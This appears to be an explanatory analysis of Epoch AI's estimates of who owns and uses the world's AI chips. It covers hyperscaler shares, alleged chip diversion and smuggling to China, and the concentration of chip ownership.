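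Who counts as the user is also debatable when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers. Epoch AI counts this capacity for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, because Microsoft paid for the chips that ran OpenAI's models on its cloud. Including those chips could raise OpenAI's figure by up to a quarter.

Using chips includes research and development as well as serving customers. Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to running its Claude models for customers, and most of the rest went to research and development, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

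#### Less than half of the world total

Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its September estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that would have been running if chips took one quarter to install.

The result depends on that delay. With a delay of two quarters, only about 12 million H100-equivalents would have been running, and 6.1 million would be 51% of them. But a longer delay would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips. Lowering the estimates for DeepMind and Meta to match brings the 6.1 million down to about 5.7 million, or 47%.

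If every developer's true figure were at the top of its range, the total would be 8.8 million, or 55% of 16 million. All five are unlikely to be that high at once, so "probably less than half" is a fair description.

### Ownership and use give different rankings

Five hyperscalers owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, while the five developers used about 38% of what was running. OpenAI owns very little of its hardware, so it hardly appears in the ownership figure, but it used about 11% of the computing power that was running. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

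Part of the difference between 71% and 38% comes from comparing whole companies with AI labs. The ownership figures count all of Google's and Meta's chips, but the estimates of use leave out the chips that run their advertising systems and other products. Rearranging Epoch AI's inputs to include those chips gives Google about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (its internal half plus DeepMind's part of the cloud half) and Meta about 1.8 million (its working chips plus its rented ones). Both companies would then rank above OpenAI, and the five users' share would rise from 38% to about 48%.

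That is still well below 71%, but the list of users doesn't include Microsoft or Amazon, which also run their own AI models and products. Either might belong in the top five, so the five largest users' share is at least 48% if the other estimates are right.

Whether it is more useful to count chips by owner or by user depends on the question. A government that wanted to know which companies could cut off an AI developer's access to chips would look at who owns and operates them. Use matters more when forecasting which developer could train the largest model. It also matters for export controls, because Chinese companies reportedly rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China, and Epoch AI doesn't include those chips in its figures for China.

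The use of AI chips may also become more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world total and both keep growing at OpenAI's pace. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast. The two companies could keep up that pace only if they took capacity from other users or chip production grew much faster.

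## What happens to the count when a reseller hides the real buyer?

In ordinary resale, each seller knows its own customer, and private invoices are the only thing that prevents outsiders from tracing the chips. Some brokers and buyers instead name one company as the end customer and pass the chips to another that could not legally receive them, which prosecutors call diversion. Most known cases involve China, because the US Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced AI chips there in October 2022.

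Diversion is harder to correct for because server makers' invoices would name the declared buyer and omit the real one. Even a researcher who could read every invoice would attribute the chips to the wrong buyer. Nvidia estimates its indirect customers' purchases partly from purchase orders, so a false name on an order could affect Nvidia's figures too.

### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the three had a company in Southeast Asia, which it calls "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use, and that many of the servers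 then went to China without a licence.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the scheme diverted at least about $510 million of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), also alleges that most of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers were diverted.

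Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, half of them Blackwells, which equal 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same rate, $1.25 billion would be about 70,000 H100-equivalents and $510 million about 29,000. So the number of chips in this case could vary almost fivefold even if every allegation is true.

Sun pleaded guilty in October, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment adding a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers, among others, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are at large,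 according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) and other reports. The charges against all three are unproven.

Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It also said in March that it was cooperating with the government and that the alleged conduct broke its policies, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in May that an internal investigation was under way.

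### Megaspeed's missing chips

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, worth about $1.7 billion at the average price of the imports.

Some of the missing chips may have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, and others may have arrived after Nvidia made its count, so the gap doesn't prove diversion. But more than a third of everything Megaspeed had imported was missing, which is a lot to explain by delays alone. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips went to China.

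Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe* (2026) reported that Megaspeed describes its business as lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Singapore's government began an investigation in February 2025 that covered possible false declarations about server purchases. It questioned Megaspeed's then chief executive but found too little evidence that she had committed a crime.

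Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). He also acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said Nvidia had not known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Days later, prosecutors made their allegation about Megaspeed, though they have not charged the company itself.

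The new indictment also complicates the count. In April, Epoch AI treated Company-1 and Megaspeed as separate companies and added their chips together. If Megaspeed's 136,000 imported GPUs include some from servers that Company-1 bought, Epoch AI may have counted those chips twice. The overlap could be small, since earlier reporting suggested that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia itself and from another server maker, Aivres. Inquisitr also reports that Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in early 2025. However, if Megaspeed's import figures leave out servers that other companies ordered for it, the 50,000 could be too low.

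### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two separate estimates, one starting from known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other from the Chinese market where dealers sell them.

#### Counting known cases

Epoch AI collected 12 cases from indictments and news investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of this total. Most of the allegations are unproven, but in one smaller case, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, and Epoch AI cites a plea deal as evidence.

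Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated reports, then increases it to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered. It runs this as a simulation with thousands of random values, but a simple version gives a similar answer:

1. Using the middle of Epoch AI's assumed ranges, the Supermicro case contributes about 106,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed about 55,000. The smaller cases add roughly 30,000, for a total of 191,000.
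2. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 80% of what was reported is accurate, which leaves about 153,000.
3. If journalists and investigators have discovered a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times as large, or about 610,000.

The simulation gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Almost all of that range comes from the last step, which adjusts for undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI thinks the share discovered could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Dividing 153,000 by those percentages gives 1.5 million and 190,000, nearly the same as the range from the simulation. No one can measure the discovery rate directly, so Epoch AI based its central value partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where the rates are about 25% and 33%.

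The discovery rate also magnifies any error in the large cases. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, the simple calculation gives about 435,000 instead of 610,000. If it diverted all 50,000 missing chips, the answer is about 790,000.

It may also be wrong to apply the same rate to every case. A scheme worth billions of dollars is probably easier to discover than a dealer's sale of a few dozen chips, so there may not be three undiscovered Supermicro-sized schemes for every known one. But prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme ran through 2024 and 2025, and they did not announce charges until March 2026, so other large schemes could still be secret.

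#### Counting sellers in China

Reselling restricted chips is legal within China, so some dealers advertise openly. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year.

The number of sellers and the number of chips each one handles are both very uncertain. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips. Multiplying the two low values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, while multiplying the two high values gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show that the total is more uncertain than either estimate alone.

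The range is even wider for 2025, when there was less reporting on the number of sellers. Epoch AI allowed for much larger sellers between April and July. The US had just restricted Nvidia's H20, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips in that period. Epoch AI then increased its total to include chips that users obtained without going through dealers. This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

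#### Combining the two

Epoch AI averages random results from the two methods, giving more weight to the known cases. This narrows the range because an unusually low result from one method is often paired with a higher one from the other. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than either method's own, so it is not a proven minimum, especially since both methods could be wrong in the same direction.

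Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. At the price per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate covers only one route, so it is compatible with Epoch AI's range. However, two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and "servers" includes machines without AI chips.

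### Earlier estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published an estimate for 2024 through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). The quantities that sellers gave implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist warned that this information was patchy and probably unreliable.

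CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their result as between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, later built on this to estimate 2025. Epoch AI compares the three in H100-equivalents:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
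| ChinaTalk | Uses Grunewald and Fist | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch AI modelled its count of Chinese sellers on their method. Epoch AI's figures are higher partly because it assumes that smugglers brought in newer chips. It thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

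Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers have officially bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips since 2022. Its median estimate for smuggled chips is about two-thirds higher, though the 90% range for that estimate includes the official total. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which US rules generally allow.

### What changes in the ownership count

Nvidia sold the smuggled chips before anyone diverted them, so they were already in its revenue and in estimates of the world total. However, the estimates may have assigned them to the wrong owner.

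Epoch AI assumes that none came from the totals for the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. Most seem to have passed through server makers or smaller cloud companies in Asia, which belong in "Other". The table shows what happens if all the smuggled chips move from "Other" to China. It covers only Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, and uses Epoch AI's approximate figures:

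| Owner | No smuggled chips moved | Low estimate (0.29) | Median (0.66) | High estimate (1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| CoreWeave and xAI | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Chinese customers | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Other | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Total | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

The hyperscalers have about 61% of Nvidia's computing power in every column, and the total never changes. But "Other" could shrink by a tenth to a half, so the number of chips owned by neoclouds, universities and ordinary companies is much less certain than the hyperscalers' total.

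An analyst who adds smuggled chips to the world total without subtracting them from "Other" would count them twice. With the median estimate of smuggled chips, that would raise a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents by about 3%. The hyperscalers' share would appear to fall from 71% to 69%, even though they owned the same number of chips.

Epoch AI's online chart can also mislead a casual reader, because it lists official and smuggled chips in China separately and hides the smuggled ones by default.

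If Nvidia had credited hyperscalers with chips that someone then diverted, the estimate of their share of the world total would be too high by about one percentage point for every 200,000 H100-equivalents diverted. Nothing in the Supermicro or Megaspeed cases suggests this, because the declared buyers were not hyperscalers. The estimates for CoreWeave and xAI are even less prone to this error because they are based mainly on working data centres.

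### Records that could identify the owner

#### End-user checks

In an end-user check, the seller or a government confirms that the declared buyer has the hardware. The Commerce Department does these checks and inspected Company-1's purchases. Some sellers do them too. Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025, and Epoch AI cites a report that Nvidia had to inspect the installation of a $120 million order because of its size.

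Checks have not always worked. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Supermicro case showed inspectors non-working replicas after the real servers had gone to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in July that enforcement still had gaps. It called for stronger and more consistent verification requirements for intermediaries.

A reliable check would show an estimator how many chips of each model a buyer had at one site on one date. It would be most useful for companies in "Other", which seldom publish such numbers. But governments and sellers usually keep the results confidential, and a buyer could move its chips after the check.

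ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US needs a "know your customer" scheme, or something similar, to learn how China is using computing power. Such rules would make cloud companies identify their customers, which would improve estimates of who uses the chips but not of who owns them.

#### Location verification

Location verification would show roughly where a working chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets a limit on the distance:

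Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replied to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it would have to be within 1,000 kilometres of it, so it could not be in mainland China. A slower reply would prove little, since network delays can make a nearby chip seem far away.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make this a legal requirement for chips covered by export controls.

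Location data could show how many of the chips in "Other" were running outside China. It would not identify their owners, because a data centre in Malaysia may hold several companies' chips. Chips in storage wouldn't send location data, so missing data would not be evidence of smuggling.

#### Ownership registers

Researchers have no public register of AI chips that lists each chip's serial number and owner and that sellers update at every sale. Such a register would solve most of the counting problem for chips sold openly, including those that pass through long chains of distributors and integrators without leaving a public record. Diverted chips would still appear under the declared buyer unless someone checked the entries against the hardware.

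Company registers record who owns a company's shares, not what equipment it has. Singapore's records show that all of Megaspeed's shares passed to a company in the British Virgin Islands in March 2023, and by that November to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman. They show that Megaspeed had total assets of almost $3 billion at the end of 2024, but not how many chips it had. Even the ownership is unclear. In September, C4ADS (2026) described a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

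Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to MPR News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). If the law firm publishes a count that outsiders can check, it could show how many of the 50,000 missing GPUs Megaspeed still has.

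## How far could these gaps change the measured share of the hyperscalers?

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracks, or roughly 14.2 million of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Their share was 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The total covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data for that quarter were not yet final.

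When Epoch AI announced its ownership data, it gave lower figures, saying that the five companies controlled "about two-thirds" of the world's computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The figures most likely differ because Epoch AI had double-counted Oracle's chips, which added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the world total. It corrected the error shortly after the announcement. Dividing 14.2 million by 21 million instead of 20 million gives 68%, which fits the announcement. The chip counts for the hyperscalers could therefore have been correct, with only the world total too large.

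### Which chips make up the 71%?

The uncertainty about intermediaries mostly concerns Nvidia's chips, which are about two-thirds of the total:

| Chip designer | H100-equivalents at end of 2025 | Share of total | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13 million | 65% | Hyperscalers about 60%, others about 40% |
| Google | Almost 4 million | 20% | Google |
| AMD | About 1.3 million | 6–7% | Mostly Meta, Microsoft and Oracle |
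| Amazon | About 1 million | 5% | Amazon |
| Huawei | About 0.7 million | 3–4% | Chinese companies |

The Nvidia total comes from Epoch AI's documentation on chip users. The Huawei figure is the sum of the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the AMD figure is what remains of the 20 million. Epoch AI leaves out the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves because the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon. Adding 500,000 H100-equivalents for these chips would raise the hyperscalers' share by less than one percentage point.

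Google's and Amazon's chips had clear owners through 2025, but the number of chips is less certain. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of Google's TPUs at 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after switching to numbers Amazon had disclosed. A Trainium2 has about 0.66 times the rated speed of an H100, so the revision removed roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents.

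The rounded figures in the table add up to 68% or 69%, not 71%. The hyperscalers' Nvidia chips contribute 39 percentage points (60% of 65%), Google's and Amazon's own chips contribute 25, and AMD's contribute between 4 and 5. The Oracle error may explain this difference too. If Epoch AI calculated the 60% while its Nvidia total was still a million too high, the hyperscalers' corrected share of Nvidia chips would be nearly 65%, and the total would be about 71%.

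### How wrong would the Nvidia estimate have to be?

Nvidia's chips are about 65% of the total, so the effect of an error in the hyperscalers' share of them is:

Change in share of all AI computing power = 0.65 × change in share of Nvidia computing power

If the hyperscalers really own 55% of Nvidia's computing power instead of 60%, their share of the total is about 3 percentage points lower, at 68%. The table compares this with other possible errors, changing one thing at a time:

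| Change | Hyperscalers' share of the total |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Share of Nvidia computing power 5 points lower or higher | 68% or 74% |
| Share of Nvidia computing power 10 points lower | 64.5% |
| Nvidia's total computing power 10% higher | Just over 70% |
| TPUs at the bottom or top of Epoch AI's range | 70% or 72% |
| Trainium2 count as it was before March 2026 | 72% |
| Oracle not counted as a hyperscaler | 66% |
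| xAI counted as a hyperscaler | 74% |

The hyperscalers' Nvidia share could plausibly be off by 5 points. Epoch AI's shares for fiscal 2026 were about 3 points above the Hyperscale figure that Nvidia published in May, and the two differed by about 15 points in one quarter. Whether Oracle or xAI counts as a hyperscaler changes the share by about as much, even though nobody disputes which chips those companies have.

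The hyperscalers' share would have to fall by 21 points to drop below half of the total. For that to happen, the estimate of their share of Nvidia's computing power would need to be about 32 points too high (21 ÷ 0.65). The five companies would then own only about 28% of Nvidia's computing power, and 4.2 million H100-equivalents credited to them would belong to others. In Nvidia's May figures, Hyperscale customers accounted for 54.5% of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026. Nearly half of that revenue would have to come from companies outside the five, which is very hard to believe.

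Several smaller errors in the same direction wouldn't be enough either. If the estimate of the hyperscalers' Nvidia share were 10 points too high and TPUs were at the bottom of their range, the five companies would still own 63%.

### Mistaking invoices for ownership

Ignoring intermediaries can cause a much larger error. Suppose hyperscalers buy half of their Nvidia chips through server makers, and an analyst counts only the chips they buy directly from Nvidia. The analyst would credit them with 30% of Nvidia's computing power instead of 60%, and would put their share of the total at about 51%.

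Nobody outside Nvidia knows the real proportion, but the company's Taiwan footnote gives an idea of the scale. At most $32.2 billion, or 17%, of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue came from Taiwan-based customers and was attributable to American and European end customers. If all of it was for hyperscalers' racks, and the same proportion held in other years, an analyst who left it out would lower their measured share of the world total by 11 percentage points, to 60%. The analyst would also miss any racks the hyperscalers bought through American server makers such as Dell.

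Counting only direct purchases can understate the hyperscalers' share but never overstate it. Treating every large direct customer as an owner can cause errors in either direction. For fiscal 2024, this method would have put the biggest buyer at 13% of Nvidia's revenue instead of about 19%. For the first half of fiscal 2027, it would probably count as Foxconn's some equipment that Foxconn was about to pass on to several others.

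### Measuring concentration

A combined share doesn't show how evenly the five companies divide their chips. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every owner's percentage share:

Index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If one company owned everything, the index would be 100², or 10,000. Ten equal owners would give 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large owners much more weight, so a company with 20% adds 400 points, while twenty companies with 1% each together add only 20.

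Epoch AI puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports its estimates for the other hyperscalers: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Together with Epoch AI's figures for CoreWeave and xAI, they give this index for the named owners:

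| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.45 million | 17.3% | 298 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.05 million | 5.3% | 28 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.8% | 8 |
| Total | 15.65 million | 78.3% | 1,260 |

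Google alone accounts for half of the points. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and one between 1,000 and 1,800 is moderately concentrated. Chip ownership isn't a market in that sense, but it would count as moderately concentrated on the same scale. The five hyperscalers would contribute at least 1,008 points however their 71% was divided, since five equal shares give the lowest total.

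Epoch AI's figures for Microsoft conflict. According to its methodology, xAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents equaled between one-seventh and one-quarter of the Nvidia computing power that each of the four largest hyperscalers owned. One-seventh would imply nearly 4 million H100-equivalents for Microsoft, more than the table shows. The table's figure fits the headline share of 71% better, because the higher figure would give the five companies 74%. The higher figure would also add about 100 points to the index.

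#### The owners without names

About a quarter of Nvidia's computing power, or some 16% of the world total, has no named owner. If a single company held all of it, the index would rise by 16², or 256 points. If 50 companies held equal amounts, each would have 0.32% and together they would add only about 5 points.

A single hidden owner isn't realistic, since it would have more than 3 million H100-equivalents, more than Amazon or Meta. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner. If no unnamed company is bigger than CoreWeave, the most concentrated possibility is three companies of CoreWeave's size and one slightly smaller, which would add about 65 points. The unnamed owners therefore probably add between 5 and 65 points to an index of 1,260.

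CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. If so, those 15 have less than 850,000 H100-equivalents between them. That limit is about a quarter of the unnamed Nvidia chips. If neoclouds own most of the unnamed chips, the owners must include many smaller neoclouds or some sizeable ones in Asia and the Middle East. Government-backed projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. These customers are also mostly private companies, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

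Uncertainty about Google's own chips affects the index more than the unnamed owners do. If Google's TPU total were at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, its share would be about 21% and the index about 1,160. At the top, they would be about 27% and 1,320. A better count of TPUs would therefore do more to settle how concentrated ownership was than a complete list of neoclouds, even though nobody doubts who owned the TPUs.

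### China's share

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total computing power at the end of 2025, about as much as Oracle alone. Their share had been falling because American companies were adding chips faster. Most of the Chinese companies' computing power came from Huawei chips, which overtook Nvidia's in China during 2025 as US restrictions interrupted sales of Nvidia's H20. Epoch AI warns that Huawei's chips may not reach their rated speed in practice.

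This figure leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's low, median and high smuggling estimates would put China's share at about 7%, 9% or 13%, and leave the hyperscalers' share at 71%. In the high case, Chinese companies together would own more than Amazon but less than Microsoft, and less than a fifth as much as the five hyperscalers combined. Closing much of that gap would take millions of smuggled chips, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale unlikely.

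"China" in these figures means all companies based in mainland China, not one owner or the Chinese government. The 5% would add 28 points to the concentration index if a single company held it, and 3 points if ten companies held equal shares. Someone comparing countries may want to treat Chinese companies as a group, but would also need to consider the American chips those companies rent abroad.

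### Which errors change the order of the companies?

An error in the estimate of Nvidia's total output changes every owner's count of Nvidia chips but hardly changes their order. If Nvidia sold 10% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, Microsoft and Meta would each have about 10% more Nvidia chips, and Microsoft would still be well ahead. Two companies' ranges can therefore overlap without putting their order in doubt.

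Errors in the companies' shares are more likely to change their ranking. Epoch AI fits those shares to a total for the whole group, so giving one company more means giving another less. An error in one company's share can therefore change the gap between the two by twice the size of the error.

Amazon leads Meta by only about 250,000 H100-equivalents, so moving one percentage point of Nvidia's computing power from Amazon to Meta would put them level. A shift of that size is well within the uncertainty, since Epoch AI raised both companies' 2025 shares by about 2 points on indirect evidence. Before the Trainium2 revision, Amazon's lead was about 700,000 H100-equivalents larger.

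Google's first place is safer. Even at the low end of the range for its TPUs, Google would have 4.1 million H100-equivalents, against nearly 3.5 million for Microsoft. The uncertainties are largely separate, because an error in the TPU count wouldn't change the estimate for Microsoft. Google could therefore lose its lead if the TPU count was too high and the larger estimate for Microsoft was correct.

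Reassigning computing power from one hyperscaler to another doesn't change their combined 71% share, but it can change the concentration index. If 5% of Nvidia's computing power belonged to Google rather than Amazon, about 3% of the world total would move from Amazon to Google, the largest owner, and the index would rise by about 100. Moving the same amount from Microsoft to Amazon would make Amazon the second-largest owner but lower the index by only about 10.

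#### The choice of unit

A different measure of computing power could also change the rankings. Epoch AI considers H100-equivalents a better guide to training than to uses that depend more on memory, as inference (running finished models for users) often does. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

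The measured growth therefore depends heavily on the unit. The hyperscalers' combined share depends less on it, because they own most of both Nvidia's chips and the alternatives. If each Nvidia chip counted for 20% more relative to other chips, the five companies would still have about 70%, but Google's share would fall from 25% to about 23%.

### Is the rise from 63% to 71% real?

A constant error would affect the trend less than the level. If Epoch AI had overstated the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's computing power by 5 points at both dates, the true figures would be about 59% and 68%, and the proportional rise would be slightly larger than reported. The trend is in doubt only if the error changed between the two dates.

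The hyperscalers' starting share, for the first quarter of 2024, could be off because the evidence for it is weaker than for the later share. Epoch AI had analysts' estimates of each company's purchases in 2024 but had to extend them backwards to 2023. Its data show only about 2.5 million H100-equivalents worldwide in that quarter, an eighth of the later total, so an omission of the same size changes the share more. The data include no TPUs from before late 2022 and no Amazon chips from before 2024. If 100,000 H100-equivalents of older hyperscaler chips were missing, the starting share would be 64% instead of 63%.

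Nvidia's chips also made up more than three-quarters of the total in early 2024. To erase the 8-point rise, the estimate of the hyperscalers' early share of Nvidia's computing power would have to be about 10 points too low. There is too little evidence from that period to rule out an error that large, but there is good reason to expect that the hyperscalers' share rose somewhat.

Part of the rise comes from Google's own chips, whose owner is not in doubt. TPUs grew from about 13% of the total to about 20%, which would have raised the hyperscalers' share by about 3 points if nothing else had changed. The other 5 points depend on the estimates of who bought everything else.

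### What has changed in 2026?

The 71% is a share of the chips sold by the end of 2025, which now make up less than half of the world's AI chips. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), the sites that Epoch AI tracked in July 2026 had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the computing power in use. That implies a world total of about 44 million, more than twice the amount sold by the end of 2025. This estimate is rough, because Epoch AI later put the share it tracked much higher, but it is not far above the 38 million that the total would have reached by July if it had tripled every year.

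The companies buying the new chips will therefore soon determine the overall shares. Suppose the world total reaches 60 million at the end of 2026, which would be another tripling. The hyperscalers' share would be:

Share = (14.2 million + their share of new chips × 40 million) ÷ 60 million

The hyperscalers' share would fall below half only if they bought less than 40% of the year's new computing power. Nvidia's figures suggest that they bought more than that, but a smaller share than before. Nvidia's hyperscale category made up 50% of its data-centre revenue in the April quarter under the older grouping, and 55–56% in the next two quarters under a grouping that included an extra company.

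As an illustration, suppose the hyperscalers bought half of Nvidia's 2026 output, each chip designer's share of new computing power matched its share at the end of 2025, and Anthropic took 15% of TPUs. The hyperscalers would then get about 59% of the new computing power, and their share of the world total would fall from 71% to about 63%, back to its early 2024 level.

A faster rise in TPU output could keep the hyperscalers' share higher. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. These had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments and about half that of all the TPUs Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

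Google no longer owns all of those chips. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Crediting Google with all 1.4 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic expected in 2026 would overstate the hyperscalers' share of a 60-million total by more than 2 percentage points.

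The potential error will grow if Broadcom and its financial partners carry out their plans. They intend to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN. At the efficiency of the current TPUv7, 20 gigawatts would be about 27 million H100-equivalents, more than the world total at the end of 2025. It could soon be as hard to determine who owns custom chips as who owns Nvidia's.

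### Forecasting how much one company could assemble

Forecasters often multiply an expected world total by a company's share. The *Compute Forecast* supplement to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by December 2027. It expected the two or three largest AI developers to have 15–20% each, or 15 million to 20 million.

The world total is less certain than the developer's share of it. The supplement assumed growth of 2.25 times a year, which would take the total from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 100 million two years later. Epoch AI's longer-run estimate of 3.3 times a year would take it to about 220 million. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter had grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that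 pace from roughly 13 million in 2025, the total would reach about 135 million. A developer with 20% could therefore have anything from 20 million to 44 million H100-equivalents, whereas raising its share from 15% to 20% would increase its computing power by only a third.

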